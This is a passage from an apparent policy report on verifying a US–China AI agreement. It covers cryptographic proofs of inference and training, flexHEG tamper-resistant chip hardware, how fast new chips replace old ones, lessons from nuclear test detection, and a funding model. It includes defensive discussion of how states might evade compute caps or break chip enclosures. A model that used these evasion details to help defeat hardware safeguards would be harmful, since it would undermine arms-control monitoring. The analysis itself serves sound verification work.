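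A proof that a program ran correctly also doesn't show that the program is something other than training. If the verifier has approved both the program and the weights, the prover only has to show that it used them. But companies change their software constantly and may not want a rival to read it. No general method can determine what every possible program does, so researchers have proposed limiting what each step may take in and how much computing it may use. These limits would exploit the fact that one training step needs millions of times more stored data than a long request, which also makes training hard to recompute. An attacker could try to shrink that gap, but would have to shrink it by a large factor.

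A proof covers only a calculation that the prover chose to declare. According to Song, the proofs show that a company has a valid record of a calculation but don't identify the chip that ran it. A state could answer every challenge correctly while other chips in the same building trained a forbidden model. Taps can tie each proof to a particular group of chips, but an inventory is still needed to find the groups that have no tap.

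In principle, a state could close part of this gap by proving that its chips were too busy with approved work to do anything else. But chips that generate text usually wait on memory and use less than half of their arithmetic capacity. Filling the rest with dummy calculations without badly slowing the useful ones is an open problem.

### How soon proofs could be ready

For inference, much of the remaining work is engineering. A treaty would need zero-knowledge proofs of single steps that work for the largest models, for contexts far longer than 1,024 tokens, and on the software companies use to serve customers. It would also need a long period of outsiders trying to forge proofs. Companies have their own reasons to pay for some of this, because a proof also reveals whether an attacker or a routing service has swapped the model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of a workshop in May,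 reports that real-time proofs for the most powerful models looked increasingly plausible in the coming years. Spot checks could arrive sooner because they don't have to run in real time.

AI could shorten the work considerably. Making proofs faster is a mathematical problem with a clear measure of success, so AI systems can try many ideas without waiting for a person to judge each one. They are also getting good at the kind of checking that proof systems need. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects.

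FlashProve shows how this might help, and its limits. The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and built a slow reference verifier in Lean to compare with the fast one. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code agree, so a person still has to read the Lean statements. The software that produces the proofs has no such guarantee. That matters less to the party checking the proofs, because a faulty proof should fail, than to the party producing them, because a bug could leak its model weights.

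Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding exactly what to prove. For a treaty, that includes the definition of training, which the two governments have to negotiate. AI also won't install the taps or open up the chip makers' closed software. And an AI system that finds missing equations for a defender can also find them for a state that wants to forge a proof, so the parties will have to keep trying to break whatever proof system they adopt, and keep updating it.

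Spot checks of inference could therefore join the near-ready group, perhaps in about two years, if a serious program started now, though production software may prove harder to match than expected. Proofs of training aren't near-ready yet. The 2029 date would look much more realistic if, in 2027, researchers working with AI produced a proof of the backward pass in real chip arithmetic for a model with at least a million parameters.

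## Tamper-proof hardware in new chips

Proofs, taps and inspectors all work poorly against undeclared chips. New hardware could help, because a manufacturer can build a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a signed permit. A state that hid such chips would have to either request permits, which would reveal the chips, or break the mechanism in each one. But engineers would need years to design and test such chips, and older chips would stay in use for years after that.

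The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, presented an early version. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of a three-part report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

### A guard beside the chip

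A flexHEG has two parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can read the data and instructions passing in both directions. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory.

As with attestation on existing chips, the guarantee processor would sign statements about what the AI chip had done. Unlike today's security components, it would have a fully public design and no other function, so its engineers would not have to trade security for speed. It also wouldn't have to rely on the AI chip's own reports. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) would ideally give it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, enough to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 computing units. It could then catch false results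 by checking random samples.

States could use the device only for reporting. The guarantee processor might then certify how much computing went into a model, roughly where the chip is, or which tests a model passed, without revealing the model. States could also have it enforce rules by blocking the AI chip if a job broke one, or if the chip had gone, say, three months without an approved update. Changing the rules would take signatures from an agreed number of parties, so neither the United States nor China could loosen them alone.

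Enforcement gives a rival some power over a state's data centers. If every update needs both signatures and one government refuses to sign, the other's chips stop within three months. Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback set of rules that would slow the chips down but that nobody could revoke. Nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback unless the users cooperated. Baker and colleagues describe a gentler arrangement, in which a few known machines on the prover's side would issue permits and the verifier would only monitor the traffic to those machines. The verifier would learn about every chip that received a permit but could not switch any of them off.

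### Counting the work behind a model

To cap the computing used to train one model, for example, the parts would work together as follows. Before the run, the operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each guarantee processor sets its count of operations to zero. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a list of every chip whose work could have contributed to that data, with the number of operations each had done. The receiving chip's guarantee processor merges this list with its own and keeps the highest number for each chip.

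The chips would keep a list of how many operations each one did, because a running total would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A added that total to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000 operations, although the two chips had done only 3,000. With a list, chip A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

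A cheater might stop a run just below the cap and feed the half-trained model into a supposedly new run as ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processors would hash any large amount of outside data and accept it only if an auditor had vouched for it, or after a long wait. With Petrie and Aarne's example of a cap of 10^26 operations and a wait of three months, reaching 10^27 operations in stages would take at least 30 months.

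Verifying more ambitious rules will take more research. For example, nobody has yet built software that can reliably determine from a log of a cluster's operations whether the chips were doing reinforcement learning. Devices of this kind can't verify some rules at all. They can't detect whether someone is searching for security flaws to repair them or to exploit them, because the program does the same calculations in both cases.

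### Sealing a chip that runs hot

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the parties only want to detect secret cheating. Inspectors can open a random sample of machines or look for broken seals. But a state that left the agreement openly could cut open every case and keep using all its chips. An enclosure meant to hold a state to a promise about the future has to disable the chip before an attacker can reach the guarantee processor.

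One way to detect an attack is to embed a fine mesh of conducting material in the enclosure's walls. Sensors continuously measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if a drill or probe breaks it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage, and a battery keeps the sensors running if someone unplugs the machine. If they detect an attack, the device wipes its secret keys. It can also ruin the chip by discharging capacitors into it, or by triggering thousands of antifuses, which are tiny links that connect permanently when a high voltage reaches them. Manufacturers could add capacitors to existing boards, but they have to design antifuses into the chip.

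Cooling makes tamper-proofing harder. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and air-cooled machines need openings that an attacker could reach through. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam that blocks any straight path, or passing the heat through the wall between two separate liquid circuits. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but some of the chips inside will fail, and nobody can replace them without opening the case, so the operator would have to install spares from the start.

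Existing enclosures have a mixed record. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for security modules. Nobody has publicly broken those four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. A security expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that researchers had broken every security module they got hold of.

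The effort each break-in takes matters more than whether a break-in is possible, and nobody has a good public estimate of that effort. Suppose a state wants to open 10,000 enclosures. If each takes a skilled team a week, ten teams would need about 19 years. If the state finds a method that takes an hour per enclosure, the same teams could finish in about six weeks by working around the clock.

### Prototypes and funding

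Petrie and Aarne outline a program, costing $10 million to $100 million, to build a tamper-evident enclosure, an open guarantee processor, a way to log every operation on a cluster, and software to check the logs against the rules. Their estimates for these parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. To save time, they would start with the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. Traffic between servers passes through this card, and data center companies can replace it without changing the AI chip, as Amazon already does in some Nvidia systems. If this fits easily into existing machines, Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years.

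Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more optimistic. They judged that engineers could probably design and test one kind of flexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it. They assumed strong political will, which has not appeared, and the public efforts are still small:

- One flexHEG prototype uses detailed power measurements as evidence of what a chip is doing.
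- TamperSec, a company that makes enclosures for AI hardware, wants to stop attackers from making nanometer-scale changes to chips, according to a hiring notice by Jonathan H.
- At BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, a talk covered how to make a graphics chip destroy itself using products that anyone can buy.
- A team listed by PL Network, a directory of technology projects, has demonstrated prototypes of open, tamper-proof hardware and raised seed money from philanthropists.
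- *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals, offers money for a full prototype that locates chips by timing their signals.

ARIA paid for the flexHEG reports, but since May 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program has concentrated on mathematical tools for assurance and on cybersecurity.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that tests some similar parts by retrofitting two existing servers, each containing eight H100s. Lucid is replacing each server's management module with one that starts before the rest of the machine and checks its components, and is adding a programmable network card. The government-funded team will attack the hardware both physically and through software. Lucid warns that the result will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to go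 from two servers to 100,000 chips.

### From design to first shipment

Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules, but Petrie and Aarne cite reports that the company takes about three years to bring a major change from design to rollout. They estimate that adding the feature to all leading chips would take one to four years. The low end would apply to a small change that a company can fit into a design already under way, while a mechanism spread throughout the chip would take longer.

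A treaty would also complicate manufacturing. Petrie and colleagues expect both sides to want to inspect the factories that make the guarantee processors, and perhaps to move that production away from other work. Otherwise a state could divert some AI chips before anyone attached the processors. Putting the guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip would make diversion harder, but it would make the hardware more complicated for outsiders to examine.

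Independent attack testing adds more time. Lucid has set aside 18 months for two servers, and a chip that has to withstand intelligence agencies should get at least as long. Attackers can start on prototypes while design continues, but they also have to test the finished chip. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers usually can't fix a flaw in a chip's circuits after making it, so a serious flaw could require another round of design. Researchers they interviewed said that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

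Petrie and Aarne then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in leading AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chip makers began in January 2027, the process would finish between September 2030 and late 2034. The total does not include separate time for attack testing.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Replacement can be fairly quick because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5 times a year. If sales keep growing at a steady rate and nobody throws chips away, the installed total grows at the same rate. One year after every new chip has the feature, the total is then 2.5 times as large, and the older chips make up 1/2.5 of it, or 40%. If capacity grows g times a year, the older chips' share after t years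 is:

1 / g^t

| Years since every new chip had the feature | Older chips' share at 2.5 times a year | Older chips' share at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |

The slower rate is plausible. Growth has already fallen from about sixfold in 2023, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that the current pace can continue past 2030, because AI would then start to use a significant share of the world's electricity.

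The table counts from the first shipment, so the years before it are additional. It also ignores chip retirement, so it overstates the share of old chips still running in ordinary data centers. But a state planning to cheat would have good reason to keep its old chips when others scrapped theirs, so a cautious verifier should not count on retirement.

The shrinking share of older chips can also be misleading. The chips that make up 6% of the world's capacity after three years made up all of it on the day of the switch. If they could train a dangerous model then, they still can, and probably a more capable one, because algorithms will have improved. The older chips would therefore still need retrofits and inspections. At the current growth rate, their share would take about four and a half years to fall to 1.5%, the share of chips that the AI Futures Project expects to escape detection. If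 capacity grew 1.5 times a year, it would take more than ten years.

The arithmetic also assumes that all manufacturers switch at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. An agreement that covered only Nvidia would miss them. If manufacturers responsible for a fifth of new computing power left the feature out, the share of computing power without it would level off at about 20% instead of falling toward zero. Chinese chip makers would also have to take part, and they might distrust a Western design.

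### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

Because of that suspicion, Cankaya advises giving mutually trusted chips very low priority. Someone can change a chip during manufacture in ways that inspectors can't find. Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering only the pattern of dopants. Because this left the circuit layout unchanged, even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

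Cankaya draws historical evidence from nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states could both trust to examine a warhead. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips, and there is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic device has no hidden weakness. An AI chip, with billions of transistors, is a far harder case. Cankaya also doubts that anyone will soon make tamper protection that a capable state can't defeat. Without it, guards and cameras would be necessary anyway, and with those in place each side could rely on its own devices, as in Cankaya's sealed room.

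FlexHEG partly addresses this problem by removing the need to trust the AI chip. Its guarantee processor treats the chip as a black box and checks its output, so both sides need to trust only the much smaller processor. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the processor's design and having experts compare randomly chosen processors with it under a microscope. This inspection would miss a change in the dopants, but they also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only on results that at least two of them produce. A saboteur would then have to corrupt two supply chains in the same way. This is close to Cankaya's method of comparing devices that different parties trust. However, each extra supplier is another party that might try to sabotage the machine.

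The nuclear precedent still counts against them, because a guarantee processor that encrypts a data center's network traffic and repeats part of a Blackwell chip's work would be far more complicated than anything arms control researchers got two states to accept. Cankaya's advice seems right for an agreement in 2028.

Short timelines are a less convincing reason to give up on tamper-proof hardware for the 2030s. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to eventually allow the smallest margins of error, because devices outside the chip can only infer what happens inside it. That would help most late in an agreement, when even a small error could hide a dangerous project. They therefore suggest starting with methods that are closer to ready and improving the chips later. They acknowledge the problems, and estimate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion.

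Harack and colleagues argue more broadly for basing agreements on hardware. Inspectors can count chips, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Controls on computing should also outlast changes in how developers build models, because any future kind of AI will need computers. They expect such controls to be precise enough to leave most computing undisturbed. But their plan relies on special-purpose verification hardware and a neutral data center, so it supports investment in lasting hardware more than it supports a shared AI chip.

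The hardware might cost little to run. Petrie and Aarne guess that companies would accept data centers costing 1–2% more, and perhaps 5% more if regulators required it. They calculate that encrypting all the data an H100 exchanges with neighboring chips would take about 3% of its computing power. Guards and inspectors, by comparison, have to be at every site for as long as the agreement lasts. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues for hardware over mathematical proofs partly because of the proofs' cost, an objection that now applies mainly to training.

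### Choices that can't wait

The parties can wait for a treaty to write the rules that a guarantee processor enforces, because they can load the rules as an update, but the circuits have to be in the chip's design. If engineers finish a chip design in 2027 without a well-protected key, a place for the guarantee processor or a set of antifuses, every chip made from that design will lack them for its whole working life. Operators could later add a seal, a camera or a different network card, but each is easier to separate from the chip. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready by 2027 for this reason. Companies are building enormous data centers between 2025 and 2030, and developers may still be using the same machines when much more powerful AI arrives.

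Because installed computing power is growing, each year that manufacturers delay the feature multiplies the amount installed without it by about 2.5. All of that unprotected capacity would need some other kind of monitoring.

Chip makers already have a commercial reason to build some of the tamper protection that verification needs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out how to protect AI models from the most capable attackers, calls for AI chips that keep a model safe even when someone physically attacks the hardware. An enclosure that keeps out thieves would also help to keep out a state trying to disable a guarantee. But a company that buys such a chip trusts the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has no need to publish the design or let a second party approve the software. If chip makers build only what their customers ask for, they could put strong tamper protection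 around a processor that Beijing or Washington would never accept. Opening the design to outside inspection and letting more than one party control updates would probably cost little if engineers planned for both from the start, but adding them to a finished chip could take another design cycle.

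## What nuclear test detection shows about early research

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons tests. In 1959 the United States began funding research on detecting underground explosions, and it continued through three decades of stalled and partial agreements. The first test ban treaty, in 1963, mostly covered tests that the parties could already detect, while later treaties drew on the research. Amodo cites the program, Project Vela, as a model for AI verification. This history gives some support to both arguments about where research should go. The same decades also produced a line of research that treaties hardly used.

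### What scientists agreed on in 1958

In the 1950s the United States wanted a control system before any agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first. Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* how President Eisenhower persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to let scientists work out what was technically possible before the diplomats met. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva to do this in July and August 1958.

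Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account that the CIA later released, lists the evidence the experts accepted: sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals, and seismic waves, which travel through the ground. In the lower atmosphere, these methods could reveal an explosion of one kiloton, about one-thirteenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Underground tests were harder to identify because distant instruments could pick up only their seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts proposed 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which would identify at least 90% of underground events of five kilotons. Inspectors would have to look into the rest, perhaps making as many as 100 visits a year.

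Barth notes that the experts had seismic records of only one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test. After the United States recorded several more that October, its seismologists concluded that the Geneva report had been too optimistic. When Soviet and American scientists met again in late 1959, the Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets estimated 3,000. They argued about which instruments to trust and which measurements to discard. American physicists also presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a huge cavity could make its signal 300 times weaker, which the Soviets dismissed as speculation.

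On each question, the scientists took the side that suited their own diplomats. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that the new American data had exaggerated the difficulty of detecting tests. With so few measurements, neither side could prove the other wrong. Evidence on AI monitoring is about as limited today, since the announced pilots cover a rack or a few servers.

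### Seven inspections or three

The dispute narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year on Soviet territory. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States wanted 20 in August 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviets withdrew their offer in 1961, but by February 1963 they were again talking of two or three, and the Americans had come down to seven.

According to Burr and Montford, Washington arrived at 20 by planning to inspect a fifth of the unidentified seismic events, which implies about 100 of them a year. Suppose a state carries out five secret tests in a year, and inspectors pick events at random:

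| Inspections a year | Unidentified events a year | Chance of inspecting at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 68% |
| 7 | 100 | 31% |
| 3 | 100 | 14% |
| 3 | 20 | 60% |

The last row assumes that seismologists have learned to recognize 80 of the 100 events as earthquakes. Three inspections then work almost as well as 20 did before, so better seismology could have closed much of the gap between the two governments. The calculation is crude because inspectors would improve their odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but they could also visit the right place and find nothing. Scoville warned that they might have to drill many hundreds of feet for proof.

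*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on lessons for AI, points out that both governments made a political judgment about how much doubt they could accept. Secrecy mattered as much as doubt. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

Khrushchev also proposed unmanned seismic stations at three places on Soviet soil. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that all three places were outside the regions with the most earthquakes, where stations would help most. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy's science adviser thought scientists knew too little about Soviet earthquakes for such stations to replace inspectors. Research could have provided that knowledge, but not in the few months that remained.

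### The treaty of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on arms control. When the final talks opened in Moscow on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev refused any inspections. The negotiators turned to a draft that the Americans and British had written the previous August, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They initialed the treaty on July 25, and it took effect in October.

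This is good evidence for working on near-ready methods. Once the political mood changed, the governments finished a treaty in ten days, with terms they could check without inspectors. They left out underground tests, the one category that still needed years of research. They also already had a draft text, which probably mattered as much as the instruments.

The existing tools did not cover everything the treaty banned, though. In 1958 the experts had recommended no method for detecting explosions at very high altitudes. Vela developed satellites to detect them, and according to DARPA's *Vela*, the first pair went up only after the signing. So even the early treaty depended partly on research that had started four years before the signing.

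The treaty ended fallout from American and Soviet tests, which Burr and Montford call a public health success, but because it left out underground tests, it also made them routine. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), found that the test limits had not reduced the amount of testing. An AI agreement that covered only very large training runs could similarly lead companies to move their effort into the everyday research that Lifland worries about.

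### What Project Vela paid for

The US Department of Defense started Vela on September 2, 1959, two months before the scientists' second meeting. Its research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), wanted to detect smaller explosions, tell them apart from earthquakes, and locate them precisely enough for inspectors to find the site. According to figures in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), spending on seismology totaled $202 million before 1970. ARPA's seismic research budgets from 1970 to 1987 total about $260 million more, not adjusted for inflation. The annual budget dropped from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $16 million by 1987.

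Much of the early money went on instruments. Many observatories had lacked properly calibrated equipment, so Vela gave stations around the world the same seismograph. *Seismograph Diplomacy* dates the first installation to 1961 and counts 75 stations by 1964. The Americans told the host countries that the project was basic science and kept quiet about its full surveillance purpose. The network peaked at about 115 stations in the early 1970s, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*.

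Seismologists became much better at recognizing explosions. By 1988 they could rule out over 90% of Soviet seismic events because they were too deep or in an implausible place for a test. For the rest, they compared the types of wave. An explosion pushes rock outward almost equally in all directions and creates mostly compression waves, while an earthquake happens when blocks of rock slide past each other, which creates mostly shear (sideways) waves. Filtering recordings by frequency also helped seismologists find explosions hidden by earthquakes. When the Soviet Union set off a half-kiloton explosion about a minute after a large earthquake, the explosion was invisible on an ordinary recording from Norway but clear once seismologists kept only the higher frequencies.

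In 1985 instruments in Norway clearly recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test 3,800 kilometers away. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that stations entirely outside the Soviet Union could identify explosions of about one kiloton if nobody tried to hide them. The 1958 experts had needed posts on Soviet soil to identify explosions as small as five kilotons.

Small tests might still be hidden. The office estimated that a large cavity could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 70, well below the 300 in the original theory, and judged that nobody could secretly build a cavity big enough to hide a test of more than ten kilotons. For smaller tests, the verifier would need stations inside the country and rules about industrial blasting.

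Some of the benefits may have come early. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* (March 1963) reported that better detection had led the chief American negotiator to suggest that international control stations might become unnecessary. The negotiator made the suggestion in July 1962, when Vela was less than three years old. The Kennedy administration disowned the remark but later cut its demand for inspections.

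### From a limit in 1974 to a ban in 1996

The two governments first limited underground tests in 1974, when they signed a treaty that capped each explosion at 150 kilotons. They planned to check compliance from outside each other's territory, which turned out to be hard. American seismologists estimated the size of Soviet tests with a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site carries it well, so the formula overestimated Soviet tests.

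In 1987 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violating the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed the limit, and that about as many American tests did when seismologists measured them the same way. At the time, the usual margin of error was a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300. Combining three independent methods that each have that margin cuts it to a factor of about 1.5. But combining methods doesn't remove an error they all share, such as a wrong assumption about the rock. Correcting a shared error requires a test explosion of known size at the site.

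The two governments arranged this in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. American and Soviet teams each used their own equipment to measure one explosion in Nevada in August and another at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the speed at which this happens shows how big the explosion is. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and was held only to demonstrate the monitors.

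In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that allowed on-site inspections for tests above 35 kilotons and on-site measurements for tests above 50. In *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged that these measures and America's own monitoring were together sufficient. Using better estimates of past tests, the committee also ruled out any major Soviet violation since 1976. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, credits the experiment with the treaty's ratification that December, 16 years after it was signed.

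Nobody has publicly run such an experiment for AI, with Chinese and American teams testing monitoring equipment together in each other's data centers.

The treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in September 1996. It provides for on-site inspections and a global monitoring system. The computer center that ARPA built for seismic data became the prototype for the treaty's data center. The monitoring system recorded all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. This history is the best evidence for the long-horizon argument, because nobody could have done 37 years of research after negotiations began.

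Even so, the research did not produce a binding ban. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) lists the United States as having signed but not ratified the treaty, which is still not in force. The Reagan administration opposed a full ban as long as the country relied on nuclear weapons, and better seismographs would not have changed that. Better tools can also raise the standard that governments demand. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the acceptable margin of error became a factor of 1.3 after the administration proposed CORRTEX, which had that margin.

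### Research that treaties hardly used

Research on confirming warheads produced much less over a similar length of time. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors have to be sure that the object in front of them is a real warhead. Measuring its radiation can show this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the design. Laboratories therefore developed information barriers, which show inspectors only whether the object passed the check.

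The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 and built prototypes, but no agreement ever used them. Britain and Norway started a similar project in 2007. Meanwhile, the main treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, bombers and the warheads counted on them. Inspectors under those treaties used simpler radiation detectors, mainly to confirm that an object was not a warhead.

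Part of the problem was the technology, since rivals struggled to trust even simple electronics. Governments also never agreed to a treaty that required inspectors to authenticate individual warheads. The work was not wasted, because designers of sealed rooms for AI have borrowed the idea, but nobody would have funded it for that reason.

Vela was a safer investment than the information barrier because the United States wanted to know about Soviet tests with or without a treaty, while an information barrier is of little use until another state agrees to let inspectors bring one in. Among AI methods, proofs of inference and theft-resistant chips look more like Vela, because companies want them anyway. Sealed rooms and chips that two governments must both approve look more like the information barrier, because their usefulness depends on a particular kind of treaty.

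### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear explosions send shock waves through the ground, so American scientists could study Soviet tests from abroad without Moscow's permission. Computation produces no comparable signal, so a verifier needs access to a data center, or equipment inside it, to learn what the chips are doing. Negotiators in 1963 could give up inspections and still have a worthwhile test ban, but an AI agreement without inspections would leave verifiers able to check little beyond large construction sites and whether data centers are drawing power.

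AI also changes faster than bombs do. A one-kiloton explosion released the same energy in 1996 as in 1958, so each improvement in detection lasted. In AI, better algorithms keep reducing the size of the smallest dangerous violation while researchers are learning to detect it. The superpowers could wait 16 years to ratify the 1974 treaty because both said they would respect its limit in the meantime. Governments negotiating over AI will have less time than that if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are even roughly right.

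Governments owned the bombs, the test sites and most of the instruments, so two leaders could order a joint experiment. AI companies and cloud providers own most of the machines that an AI agreement would cover. Daley's hypothetical agreement would use national law to require these companies to keep tamper-evident records. Owning the machines also gives companies a say in what inspectors may see.

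Daley also doubts that the incentives for AI agreements match those for arms control. Some arms control agreements worked because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. A state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has much less reason to accept limits, and better monitoring can't change that.

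## Dividing research between early and late methods

A funder who wants verification to be ready has to choose between methods that mature at different times. The choice depends on when governments might reach an agreement, how much the money would speed up each method, and how much a working method would be worth. Nobody knows these numbers, but a simple calculation shows which matter most. It also shows that short timelines do less to determine the choice than they seem to.

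### A calculation with invented numbers

The value of funding a method is a sum over the dates when a governance window might open:

value = sum of (chance of a window) × (readiness added) × (worth if ready)

Readiness added is how much the funding raises a method's chance of being ready in time. If retrofits have a 20% chance of being ready for a window in 2028 without the funding and a 60% chance with it, the readiness added is 40 percentage points.

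The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose exactly one window opens, either in 2027–28, around 2030 or around 2035. A funder can pay for one of two research programs that cost the same, one on retrofits and the other on proofs and new chips.

| | 2027–28 | About 2030 | About 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a window, short timelines | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of a window, long timelines | 10% | 30% | 60% |
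| Readiness added for retrofits | 40 points | 30 points | 5 points |
| Readiness added for proofs and new chips | 2 points | 30 points | 40 points |

Money for retrofits adds little by 2035, because somebody would probably have built them by then anyway. Proofs and new chips can't be finished by 2027–28, so funding them adds almost nothing in those years. Ready retrofits are worth 1, and proofs and new chips are worth 2, assuming they are harder to cheat and would make an agreement last longer.

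Under short timelines, funding retrofits is worth:

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.335

Funding proofs and new chips is worth:

2 × (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.284

The same sums for the other cases give this table:

| | Retrofits | Proofs and new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 0.335 | 0.284 |
| Long timelines | 0.16 | 0.664 |
| Short timelines, both worth 1 | 0.335 | 0.142 |
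| Long timelines, both worth 1 | 0.16 | 0.332 |

Retrofits do slightly better than proofs and new chips under short timelines, but proofs and new chips do four times as well under long ones. A funder who was 75% sure of short timelines would still do better with proofs and new chips, by 0.379 to 0.291. Only a funder more than about 91% sure would choose retrofits. If both programs were worth the same, that threshold would drop to about 47%.

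Two people with the same forecast can disagree about funding because they disagree about how much better the later methods would be. Under the short timelines, proofs and new chips have to be worth at least 2.4 times as much as retrofits to be the better choice. That ratio seems too high for an agreement in 2028, which inspectors could help enforce and governments would expect to revise. It is more plausible for an agreement that has to hold through the 2030s, when even a small hidden project could be dangerous.

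The example assumes that a window opens. September's summit shows how hard that is to judge. Two weeks beforehand, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, but at the summit the presidents agreed only to talk and to warn each other. If there is a 40% chance that no window opens, every value in the table falls by 40% and the ranking stays the same. The lower values would matter to a funder choosing between verification and other work, such as alignment research.

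### Splitting the money

Grouping proofs with new chips hides a difference in how soon each could be ready. Spot checks of inference may be about two years from use, while tamper-proof chips need at least one design cycle. If money for proofs added 20 points of readiness in 2027–28 instead of 2, the second program would be worth 0.5 under short timelines and would easily beat retrofits. If proofs were worth no more than retrofits, the second program would be worth 0.25 and would lose to retrofits. Proofs of inference therefore deserve their own budget line, separate from proofs of training and new chips.

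A funder can also split the original budget equally between the two programs. The value of splitting depends on how much of each program's gains half the money would buy. If it buys 70%, because researchers do the most useful work first, then under short timelines splitting is worth 0.433, more than either program alone. If it buys only 40%, because a half-built monitoring system is of little use, splitting is worth 0.248 and the funder should put the whole budget into one program.

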